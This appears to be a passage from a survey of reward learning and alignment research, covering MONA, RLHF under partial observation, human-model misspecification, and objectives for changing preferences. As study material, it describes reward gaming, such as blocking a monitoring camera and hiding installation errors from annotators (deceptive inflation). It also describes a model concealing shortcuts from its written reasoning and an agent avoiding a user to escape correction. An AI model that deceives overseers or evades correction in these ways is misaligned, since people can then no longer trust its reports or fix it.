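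The last setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could earn 2 points by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon and found that, with accurate approval, a one-step agent pushed in one box as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When they added noise to the approval, one-step agents became less reliable. An intermediate horizon could then be long enough for the agent to complete the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

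MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision. The agent again learned to encode nationality in its tone, this time to influence the frozen model.

Bob's example shows the same difference. If the approval for showing him a conspiracy theory is the 200 points that converted users give over the next two steps, the one-step total is $-100+200=100$. Inaction earns $10+20=30$, so the system converts him. If an overseer thinks converting him would be harmful and withholds approval, the system leaves him alone. The two methods have different objectives, even though both optimise one step at a time, because Jiang and colleagues estimate the future from recorded outcomes and MONA relies on an overseer's judgement.

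This puts MONA in tension with the earlier proposal to let customers see the outcome of a chatbot's advice before they rate it. Hindsight can expose a false claim about a laptop's battery. MONA can't fix problems like this, which occur within a single reply, and Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't prevent sycophancy. But they warn that outcome-based feedback can reward strategies that nobody understands, and they prefer to deal with single-step problems by helping overseers judge better.

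MONA also limits what an agent can learn. In a 2016 match, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people might not be able to evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they consider better monitoring sufficient.

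MONA's protection also depends on the size of a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that an overseer can evaluate accurately. If a single step includes writing both the tests and the code, trivial tests can raise the reward for that step, and MONA no longer removes the incentive to write them.

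## What the method assumes the person knows and how well they choose

MONA depends on an overseer who can tell in advance which steps are good. All reward learning depends on similar assumptions about what people know and how they choose based on what they want. If such an assumption is wrong, unlimited data won't correct it. The choices still determine a reward function, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, but that function might not be the person's own.

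### Separating goals from mistakes

Suppose an owner always steers the vacuum robot across the rug. They may want speed. They may instead care about the rug but find the controls so confusing that they always pick the path they like least. Or they may have no preference and steer that way out of habit. All three explanations predict the same steering, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching more of it.

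Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and errors. An observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ exactly still has to split it into a planner and a reward with $p(R)=\pi$. Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, because every $R$ fits a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Whatever an assistant then does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible. Watching the person in more environments resolves some of the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues studied, but it needn't resolve this one, because the person could be making mistakes everywhere.

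An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three poor explanations turn out to be very short once the program contains $\pi$:

| Planner | Reward | What an assistant maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
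| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what $\pi$ does, otherwise 0 | Copy the person, mistakes included |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what $\pi$ does, otherwise 0 | Avoid whatever the person does |

Any explanation has to generate $\pi$, so none can be much shorter than $\pi$, and these three are only a few instructions longer. A sensible explanation has to specify much more, such as the fact that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes the sensible explanation longer than the poor ones. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged and barely affects the length, so simplicity hardly distinguishes what somebody wants from the opposite.

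Critics reply that this argument would also count against preferring simplicity in physics, where that preference seems to work. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and they could divide it badly, with a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Critics also argue that a sensible explanation of human behaviour can be complicated and still be the shortest one available. If brains contain goals and a procedure for pursuing them, a short program for human behaviour might have to contain both.

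A defender can answer that physicists use the laws and the initial conditions together to make predictions, so errors in where to divide them cancel out. An assistant discards the planner and maximises the reward alone, so errors in dividing planner from reward remain in its objective. The reversal argument also holds even if the sensible explanation is the shortest, though it weakens the more strongly we favour short explanations. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability and the reversed version needs ten extra bits, the sensible version is about 1,000 times as probable. But the choice of programming language determines which version needs the extra bits, and that seems a poor basis for deciding what people want.

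The dispute is only about simplicity, and both sides can accept that behaviour doesn't determine a reward function without some further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they define what counts as sensible behaviour and nobody can learn them from observation alone. People often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person went wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions. RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that the option an annotator chooses most often is the better one.

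### Annotators who see only part of what happened

The formula also assumes that annotators know what they are comparing. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF optimises when they don't. Let $G(\tau)$ be the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$. The annotator sees only an observation $O(\tau)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(\tau'\mid O(\tau))$ about which trajectory produced it. To the annotator, the trajectory looks as good as the average over this belief:

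$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(\tau))}\big[G(\tau')\big].$$

A Boltzmann-rational annotator then prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_1)-G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_2))\big)$. A developer who assumes that annotators see everything fits the same formula with an unknown total $\hat G$ in place of $G_{\text{obs}}$. The only way to match every choice frequency is to set $\hat G$ equal to $G_{\text{obs}}$ plus a constant. The best policy therefore maximises

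$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\big],$$

which measures how good its behaviour looks, instead of the true expected reward $J(\pi)$. More labels only make the estimate of $G_{\text{obs}}$ more precise. The derivation assumes that chance doesn't affect what the annotator sees of a given trajectory. It applies to DPO as well as to RLHF with a reward model.

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such a policy can go wrong. The *overestimation error* of a trajectory is $G_{\text{obs}}-G$ when this is positive and 0 otherwise, and the *underestimation error* is $G-G_{\text{obs}}$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows

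- *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$;
- *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower $J$.

In the first case, the policy looks better than it is by misleading the annotator. In the second, it gives up real reward to show the annotator how well it is doing.

They prove that whenever RLHF's best policy isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy isn't best by RLHF's standard, RLHF's policy must show at least one of these faults relative to the truly optimal one. This is because $J_{\text{obs}}$, averaged over trajectories, equals $J$ plus the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. If RLHF's policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, its overestimation error must be higher or its underestimation error must be lower.

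In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. Success earns 10 more points and failure loses 5. The assistant can also run the installation with a setting that suppresses error messages. Suppose the person deducts 1 more point for a hidden failure. The annotator sees only the log. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the assistant never tried to install it, for a total of 1, or that it failed and hid the error, for a total of −5. If the annotator assigns probability $h$ to a hidden failure, the expected total is $1-6h$. The table assumes that the installation works half the time.

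| Policy after installing the drivers | True average | How it looks if $h=0.5$ | How it looks if $h=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

When the person is moderately suspicious, RLHF's best policy hides errors, which is called deceptive inflation. An open failure scores −4 in total, so hiding it looks better whenever $1-6h>-4$, which means $h<5/6$. If the person deducts $r$ points for hiding instead of 1, the threshold becomes $5/(5+r)$.

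Greater suspicion solves the problem in this table but can cause another. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after the drivers and collect 1 point. But at $h=0.9$, stopping looks worth −4.4, while trying openly looks worth its true average of −2.5. RLHF's best policy is then to make a bad attempt openly, because doing so shows that nothing is hidden. This is overjustification. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to stop. A hidden attempt always looks better than stopping, because it leaves either the same log or a visible success.

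The problem would disappear if annotators knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, because their estimates would then be right on average. A more realistic remedy is to build the annotator's belief into the learning method. In four simulated settings, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the annotator's belief found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the labels were compatible with several reward functions that have different best policies. In that setting, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the labels determine only an average value for the two cases. A reward function fits every label even if it gives an enormous bonus to successful installations with errors suppressed and a matching penalty to successful installations without suppression.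 Even where the labels determine the total rewards, the method requires knowledge of what annotators believe, and real annotators don't hold beliefs about every detail of a computer system.

Google reported a related effect on 13 October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and one training run accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the text, just as the assistant can avoid a bad log by installing CUDA correctly or by suppressing the error. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

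Annotators may also not know which options they have. Suppose a shopper loves cashews but buys peanuts because the cashews are in another aisle. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they prefer peanuts. According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, in the most extreme case the person's choice is the worst, by their true reward, of the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot moves strongly towards the opposite reward. A designer who is unsure which options the person had can deliberately err towards the least harmful kinds of mistake.

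### Showing people what happened next

If an annotator ran a program that needs CUDA the next day, they would discover a hidden installation failure. With that extra observation, $G_{\text{obs}}$ would match $G$ for the failed installation, and hiding the error would gain nothing. This hindsight feedback changes what the annotator knows but keeps the same formula for how they choose.

*RLHS* simulates the outcome that customers see before they rate a chatbot's advice, so its objective also depends on the simulator. In the laptop example, learning the truth lowers the shopper's rating of the false answer from 5 to 1 and raises the rating of the honest one from 2 to 4. Suppose the simulation reveals the truth about the battery with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the ratings unchanged. The average ratings are then $5-4q$ for the false answer and $2+2q$ for the honest one, so training favours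 honesty only if $q$ is above one half.

If the simulator relies on the chatbot's description of the laptop, $q$ is zero and the ratings are no better than immediate ones. The simulator therefore needs a source of information that the chatbot can't influence, such as the laptop's actual specifications. The ratings also depend on which consequences the simulator shows. A simulated week reveals a weak battery but not a hinge that breaks after a year, so the chatbot can still gain by lying about the hinge. Finally, the customer has to react to a description of a flat battery roughly as they would to an actual flat battery.

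### Random and systematic errors

Even a fully informed person makes mistakes. The Boltzmann model allows for them through the rationality coefficient $\kappa$, and a wrong value of $\kappa$ is often harmless. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of $\kappa$ and the reward, so a learner that assumes half the true $\kappa$ infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, but doubling every reward doesn't change which policy has the highest total. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same scaling for demonstrations.

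The size of the rewards does matter when they are weighed against something else. In RLHF's standard objective, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the policy moves further from its starting model than the developer intended. In an assistance game, inflated rewards make a question seem more worthwhile relative to the burden of answering it.

When a learner has little data, it is safer to assume too little rationality than too much. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a learner in grid worlds with four assumed levels of rationality for each of four kinds of demonstrator, from random to optimal, and found that slight underestimates did better than overestimates. The vacuum robot example suggests why. If the owner is unreliable, with $\kappa=0.1$, a press of the off button should raise the robot's belief in *rug care* from 50% to 55%.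 A robot that assumes $\kappa=3$ would raise it to 99.99%, even if the owner had pressed the button by accident.

Systematic errors are worse, because they don't average out. Suppose a burger gives someone 3 points of enjoyment today but loses them 5 points tomorrow, when they feel ill. A salad gives 1 point and has no after-effects. The person thinks only about today and otherwise follows the Boltzmann formula with $\kappa=1$, so they order the burger 88% of the time. A learner considers two reward functions, the true one and one in which burgers have no after-effects, and assumes that the person takes tomorrow into account. Such a person would order the burger 5% of the time under the true reward function and 88% of the time under the other. After nine burgers and one salad, the odds favour the wrong reward function by more than 30 billion to 1. The learner then orders burgers for the person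 every day, although each is really worth −2, and seeing more of the person's own orders only makes it more certain.

A learner that correctly modelled the person as ignoring tomorrow would infer nothing about after-effects from the orders and would keep its original belief, which is better than the result above. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, also found in simulations that treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational can be worse than learning nothing. They simulated biased people by changing one part of how an ideal planner calculates value. For example, some ignored distant rewards, some expected good outcomes too often, and some overestimated their control over chance.

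They also found that a bias can make people easier to learn from. For example, a far-sighted driver merges behind another car whether or not they like speed, because that is the better plan either way. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so a learner that models the short-sightedness can infer the preference from the manoeuvre. In small random environments, every bias they tried except one based on loss aversion was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality. A learner given the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed random noise. All of this requires a learner that models the right type of bias, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's result it can't infer that type from behaviour alone. The researchers used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function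 well enough to check the answer.

No model of people will ever be exactly right, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The proof applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, the person's true behaviour could be as close as we like to the model in every situation, and make each recorded action the most likely, yet the error in the inferred reward would be enormous. The proof constructs this behaviour by changing the model's probabilities at exactly the recorded actions and almost nowhere else, and real people are unlikely to differ from a model in that way.

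Their second theorem rules out such cases by requiring behaviour to change smoothly as the reward changes. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. If $\theta^*$ describes the reward inferred with the correct model of the person and $\tilde\theta$ the one inferred with the assumed model, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{true behaviour in } s\,\|\,\text{assumed behaviour in } s)\big],$$

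where $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. The amount of data doesn't appear on the right, so collecting more of it doesn't tighten the bound, but a better model of people does. In their tests with simulated biases, and with people's own play in the game Lunar Lander, small errors in the model didn't produce large errors in the reward.

This is encouraging for reward learning, but the result has two limits. It is reassuring only when the person is close to the assumed model, so it doesn't contradict the burger example, where a person who ignores tomorrow is very far from that model. The bound also covers the reward function's parameters, not what happens when an agent maximises it. Hong and colleagues point out that some new environments amplify even a small difference between two reward functions.

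### People who are still learning what they like

In an assistance game, the person knows $\theta$ from the start, but real people often have to try something to find out whether they like it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this as a bandit problem, in which each option, or *arm*, gives a random reward with an unknown average. In each round, the person suggests an arm to the robot, the robot pulls that arm or another one, and only the person sees the reward.

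If the person already knows their preferences and only makes random mistakes, the robot can help by pulling whichever arm the person has suggested most often. It then makes only a finite number of mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail forever if the person is still learning what they like. Suppose someone's usual lunch satisfies them half the time and a new dish would satisfy them 80% of the time. If their first try of the new dish is a bad meal, which has a 20% chance, they rate it below the usual lunch and stop asking for it. The robot takes the many requests for the usual lunch as a preference and keeps ordering it, so neither of them finds out more about the new dish.

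A better robot usually follows the person's most frequent request, but also orders every dish now and then, less and less often, to do the exploring that the person would have neglected. Chan and colleagues prove that this robot's average loss per round shrinks to zero if the person most often suggests whatever has done best so far.

A person who chooses badly alone can be easier to help than one who chooses well. Suppose someone requests dishes from a robot, and each meal is either good or bad. The person requests the same dish again after a good meal and switches at random after a bad one. Alone, this person would keep returning to poor dishes and never settle on the best. But the robot can infer from each request exactly whether the last meal was good, so it can run any standard bandit algorithm and do as well as if it observed the quality of each meal directly. A robot that treated the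 same requests as noisy evidence of which dish is best would lose most of this information.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask how much an observer can infer about a learner's reward function just by watching. Their first kind of learner has *no regret*, which means that its average loss compared with the best fixed choice shrinks to zero. The observer can identify a nearly best action by predicting that the learner's last action is the best one, but no method can reliably recover the rewards themselves. A learner who ends up always eating the new dish would behave the same whether the usual lunch was almost as good or far worse, so an assistant could serve the favourite but wouldn't know how long it was worth queuing for.

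The second kind of learner follows the Boltzmann formula with estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. Its long-run choice frequencies depend on the differences between the rewards, so the observer can recover the rewards if it already knows $\kappa$ and their sum.

Wrong assumptions about a learner's initial beliefs seem less serious than wrong assumptions about how they choose. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) gave an observer a wrong assumption about a simulated learner's initial uncertainty over one of four arms. The observer's errors were largest early on and generally shrank as the learner gained experience, because the learner's observations came to outweigh their initial beliefs.

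### People whose impulses and interests conflict

Someone can know what is good for them and still not do it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user as having a deliberate part that decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive part that decides for how long. For example, someone may enjoy calm music more while working, but keep listening once a singer they love comes on, even though the songs are distracting. The algorithm maximises the length of engagement, which the impulsive part decides.

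Suppose the person listens to ten songs when they accept a recommendation of the singer, and four when they accept calm music. If they always accept both, the algorithm learns that the singer is the better recommendation. To reverse this, they must accept the singer less than 40% of the time, so that the expected number of songs falls below four. Each time they refuse, they miss music they would have enjoyed a little.

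Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the user looks. Suppose a work session is worth 1 point with the singer, 3 with calm music and 0 with neither, and the algorithm switches to calm music after five refusals. A user with discount factor $\gamma$ gains by refusing if $3\gamma^5>1$, or $\gamma$ above about 0.80. A less patient user accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm goes on optimising for their impulses. In Shirali's model, too, users can steer the algorithm only if they look beyond a critical horizon; otherwise it steers them. Steering is harder when some users really do want the tempting item, because the algorithm has to tell the two kinds of user apart.

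Shirali's remedy is a signal that takes a little effort to send, such as an extra click that says the user doesn't want more of this. In the example, suppose the user can keep listening to the singer but loses 0.2 points a session by clicking, and the algorithm switches after five clicks. Clicking is then worthwhile for any $\gamma$ above about 0.62. The reward function and the impulses haven't changed, but the algorithm now receives a kind of feedback that the impulsive part doesn't control.

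### Literal and teaching humans

People also differ in whether they try to teach the robot. A *literal* person does the task as they would alone, while a *teaching* person chooses actions that also show the robot what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that an assistant that expects the wrong kind of person can be impossible to correct.

In their example, a tower of two blocks stands on a table. The person adds one block, and then the robot adds one. One target shape, which we can call *wide*, needs both new blocks beside the tower. The other, *tall*, needs one beside it and one on top. A person who wants *wide* has to place their block at the side, while a literal person who wants *tall* can start with either block and chooses at random. If the robot's initial belief in *wide* is $b$ and it sees a block go to the side, Bayes' rule gives

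$$P(\textit{wide}\mid\text{side})=\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. The robot then puts its block on top and completes *tall*. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot concludes that they want *tall* and adds one at the side. A person who wants *wide* therefore cannot get it, even though they act perfectly and the robot reasons correctly from its assumptions.

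A robot that expects the person to teach concludes that a block at the side means *wide*, because somebody who wanted *tall* could have avoided confusion by starting with the top block. If the person does teach, this robot builds the right shape whatever its initial belief. The table gives the share of games that end with the right shape if 20% of people want *wide* and the robot knows this.

| Robot | Literal people | Teaching people |
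|---|---|---|
| Expects literal people | 80% | 80% |
| Expects teaching people | 60% | 100% |

The 60% reflects the usual objection to robots that expect teaching, which is that they mistake accidents for signals when people act literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that such a robot still gives people more control. Someone who gets the wrong shape can learn to start with the top block, but nothing they learn will make the other robot build *wide*. This is a good argument for a robot that the same person uses every day, but a weaker one for a single encounter. The paper's guarantee also requires a person who almost never makes mistakes and a task where sending the signal has no downside.

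Assistance games are sometimes favoured because they give the robot a reason to let people switch it off, but this reason also depends on the user model. The robot obeys only if it takes the button press as evidence that stopping is best. Under both of the vacuum robot's candidate reward functions, driving around the rug is worth 2 points and stopping is worth 0. A robot that could ignore the button would therefore drive around the rug after any press, however reliable it believed the owner to be. If the owner pressed the button because a toddler was sitting beside the rug, the robot would drive towards the toddler, because neither reward function accounts for toddlers. RLHF-trained systems can have the same gap in their rewards, but in an assistance game the gap also undermines the correction, because the robot interprets the correction using the same candidate reward functions.

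### Language models as stand-ins for users

Several methods described earlier train an assistant with a language model playing the user. This simulated user is also a user model, but it has no formula to inspect. Training adapts the assistant to whatever the simulated user tends to do, such as answering every question patiently or stating the full request.

The example with ten situations shows how this can change the best policy. A right action earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 1. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of the right action. Acting at once is worth 8 points on average. Asking is worth 9 if the user always answers, so an assistant trained with a perfectly patient simulated user should ask. Now suppose that 30% of real users ignore the question, and the assistant then acts on its original belief. Asking is worth $0.7\times9+0.3\times7=8.4$ points,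 which is still better than acting at once. But if those users leave, the assistant gets only the 1-point loss for asking them. Asking is then worth $0.7\times9-0.3=6$ points, so the policy that was best in training is worse than acting at once.

The earlier results on user simulators and on Minecraft suggest that a simulator's realism matters more than its general ability. Complaints that CollabLLM asked for information people had already given are consistent with this, because an assistant can't learn to avoid such questions from a simulated user that never gets annoyed.

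## Objectives designed for preferences that change

Suppose a developer had a perfect model of Bob, the user whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist, including both of his reward functions and the effect of every recommendation on his state of mind. The developer would still have to decide which version of Bob should judge the recommendations. Carroll and colleagues argue that better reward learning can't settle this, because it is a question about values. They compare eight objectives. Real-time, initial, final and myopic reward each lead to questionable influence in at least one of their examples, and the other four are attempts to improve on them.

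### Natural shifts, a ban on influence, and a privileged self

Initial reward can lock people into views they would otherwise have outgrown. *Natural-shifts reward* avoids this by letting the judge change as the person would have changed without the system:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy that always does nothing. Suppose Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist. Left alone, he returns to his natural state after one step, so influenced Bob judges the first step and natural Bob judges the rest. Over three steps, the best policy shows him one last conspiracy theory and then stops, for $100+10+10=120$ points. Initial reward would have kept him a conspiracy theorist.

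This objective still fails for Derek, the would-be poet. His preferences wouldn't change without the assistant, so the objective evaluates every step by his original ambition, and the highest-scoring policy turns him into a poet who hates being one. The objective also can't improve on what would have happened anyway. If Bob would have stayed a conspiracy theorist on his own, the system keeps feeding his beliefs.

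*Constrained real-time reward* maximises real-time reward but forbids influence outright:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[U_{\text{real-time}}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Because the system can't gain by changing the person, it seems safe to let it maximise their ratings at each moment. A recommender could show Bob cooking videos, for example, if they left his state of mind as it would have been without the recommender. But cognitive states include moods and beliefs, and their distribution must match that baseline exactly, so even a video that cheers Bob up breaks the rule. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the only optimal policy is to do nothing.

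*Privileged reward* picks one cognitive state $\theta^*$ and lets it judge everything:

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big].$$

This makes sense if one version of the person has the right preferences. That version can be hypothetical, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but nobody can collect labels from a hypothetical person. A developer who privileges a real state of mind has to defend the choice, and even after a good choice, the best policy may still change the person's preferences. If $\theta^*$ is Derek's ambitious self, the best policy again makes him an unhappy poet, which moves him away from the self whose judgement it follows.

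### A veto for every version of the person

Carroll and colleagues' fourth proposal allows influence, but only if no version of the person is worse off for it. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ as judged throughout by cognitive state $\theta$. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

for every $\theta$ that the person could reach under some policy. The *ParetoUD* objective then requires a policy from this set that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy in the set is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others. It never has to compare one version's points with another's.

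For Bob, this permits only inaction. Each conspiracy theory lowers the total by 110 points in natural Bob's judgement and raises it by 200 in influenced Bob's, so natural Bob's judgement rules out every one. Influenced Bob gives three steps of inaction −300 points, but this doesn't rule out inaction, because it is the baseline that other policies have to beat. When the two versions disagree completely, ParetoUD gives the result preferred by the version that favours the status quo.

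It permits more when the versions agree that the status quo is bad. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Suppose the three possible Taylors give these scores:

| Who is judging | Staying stuck | Becoming a cook | Becoming a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided Taylor | 0 | 5 | 5 |
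| Taylor the cook | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Taylor the teacher | 0 | 3 | 10 |

No single policy is best for all three, but all three prefer either career to staying stuck. Both forms of encouragement therefore satisfy ParetoUD, and inaction doesn't, because it isn't Pareto efficient. Taylor's case is thus a counterexample to *Constructive Alignment*, which criticises ParetoUD on the ground that inaction always satisfies it. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, but it isn't always Pareto efficient.

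ParetoUD doesn't determine which career the system should encourage. Carroll and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily and suggest that future work could use a voting rule. The result also depends on which changes the system could make to Taylor's preferences. If it could turn Taylor into someone who loved having no career, this fourth Taylor would veto both options, even if the system was never going to make that change. A system that can change people in more ways therefore faces more vetoes.

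Requiring unanimity can also permit influence that makes someone miserable. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. His original self rates drinking two units at 0 and one unit at −1. His frightened self rates two units at −5 because of the worry, and one unit even lower because it is further from his new target. Every version of Charlie prefers two units to one, so frightening him counts as unambiguously desirable. The worry doesn't count against it, because it lowers frightened Charlie's rating of both options equally. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is implausible and leave open whether the result is acceptable.

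The table compares the best policies in four of their other examples, where inaction for the news reader means showing ordinary news.

| Objective | Bob, initially in his natural state | Derek | Trusting news reader | Diana, tired on the couch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait | Doesn't nudge her |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news | Doesn't nudge her |
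| Privileged, using the original self | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait | Doesn't nudge her |
| Privileged, using the changed self | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows news | Nudges her to exercise |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news | Doesn't nudge her |

A system that optimises constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD avoids the bad outcomes by doing nothing in all four cases. Only one objective leads the system to get Diana off the couch, and it also leads the system to convert Bob.

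### Planning with the current reward function

An older line of research asks how to stop an agent from tampering with its own reward function. Let $\theta_t$ be the reward function installed in the agent at time $t$. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises $\sum_t R(s_t;\theta_t)$, so the agent can gain by replacing its reward function with one that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter analyse *current-reward planning*, in which an agent choosing an action at time $k$ maximises

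$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(s_t;\theta_k).$$

It judges all future states by its present reward function, so it gains nothing from an easier one later.

An agent that plans with its current reward function may still have an incentive to protect that function. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a robot should gather diamonds, but its initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the robot walks past, and the robot can change the reward function itself by stepping on certain floor tiles. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both. A current-reward planner that foresees its own correction avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it instead plans as though it will follow its present reward function forever, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected on the way and gathers diamonds as intended.

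Everitt and Hutter show that this last agent has no incentive to influence its reward function if that function affects the world only through the agent's own actions and scores the state of the world but not later reward functions.

The first assumption is plausible for a program inside a robot but not for a person's preferences, because preferences affect what people do. An assistant rewarded for its user's health could earn more reward by making the user love vegetables, since the user would then eat more of them. It could do this even though its own reward function stays the same.

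### Learning that a system can't influence or rig

A designer can restrict how the system learns a new reward function instead of fixing the current one. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking earns 10 points under the banker reward function, and medicine earns 1 under the doctor reward function.

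A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the right reward function, and the agent's experience only reveals those facts. Formally, if $h$ is the agent's complete history and $\mu$ is a possible world,

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h),$$

where $P(R\mid\mu)$ doesn't depend on what the agent does. A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same for every policy, at every point in the interaction. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones can still be influenced.

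| What the child believes | Goal expected from asking the mother | Goal expected from asking the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable, but influenceable |
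| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the second row, the parents may disagree, and the child's goal then depends on which parent the child asked. No fact about the world makes one answer right, so the process is influenceable.

Riggable learning can lead to absurd choices. Suppose asking the mother loses 1 point under both reward functions. The child in the last row still asks her, because that yields $10-1=9$ points, compared with 1 point from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better under either reward function alone.

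In a grid-world version, Armstrong and colleagues found that an agent could also avoid learning. Both parents would have said doctor, and the agent had this information. As long as it asked neither parent, its reward function stayed an equal mix of the banker and doctor reward functions. It therefore collected the banker's money, which scored 4.9 under the mix but −0.1 under the doctor reward function.

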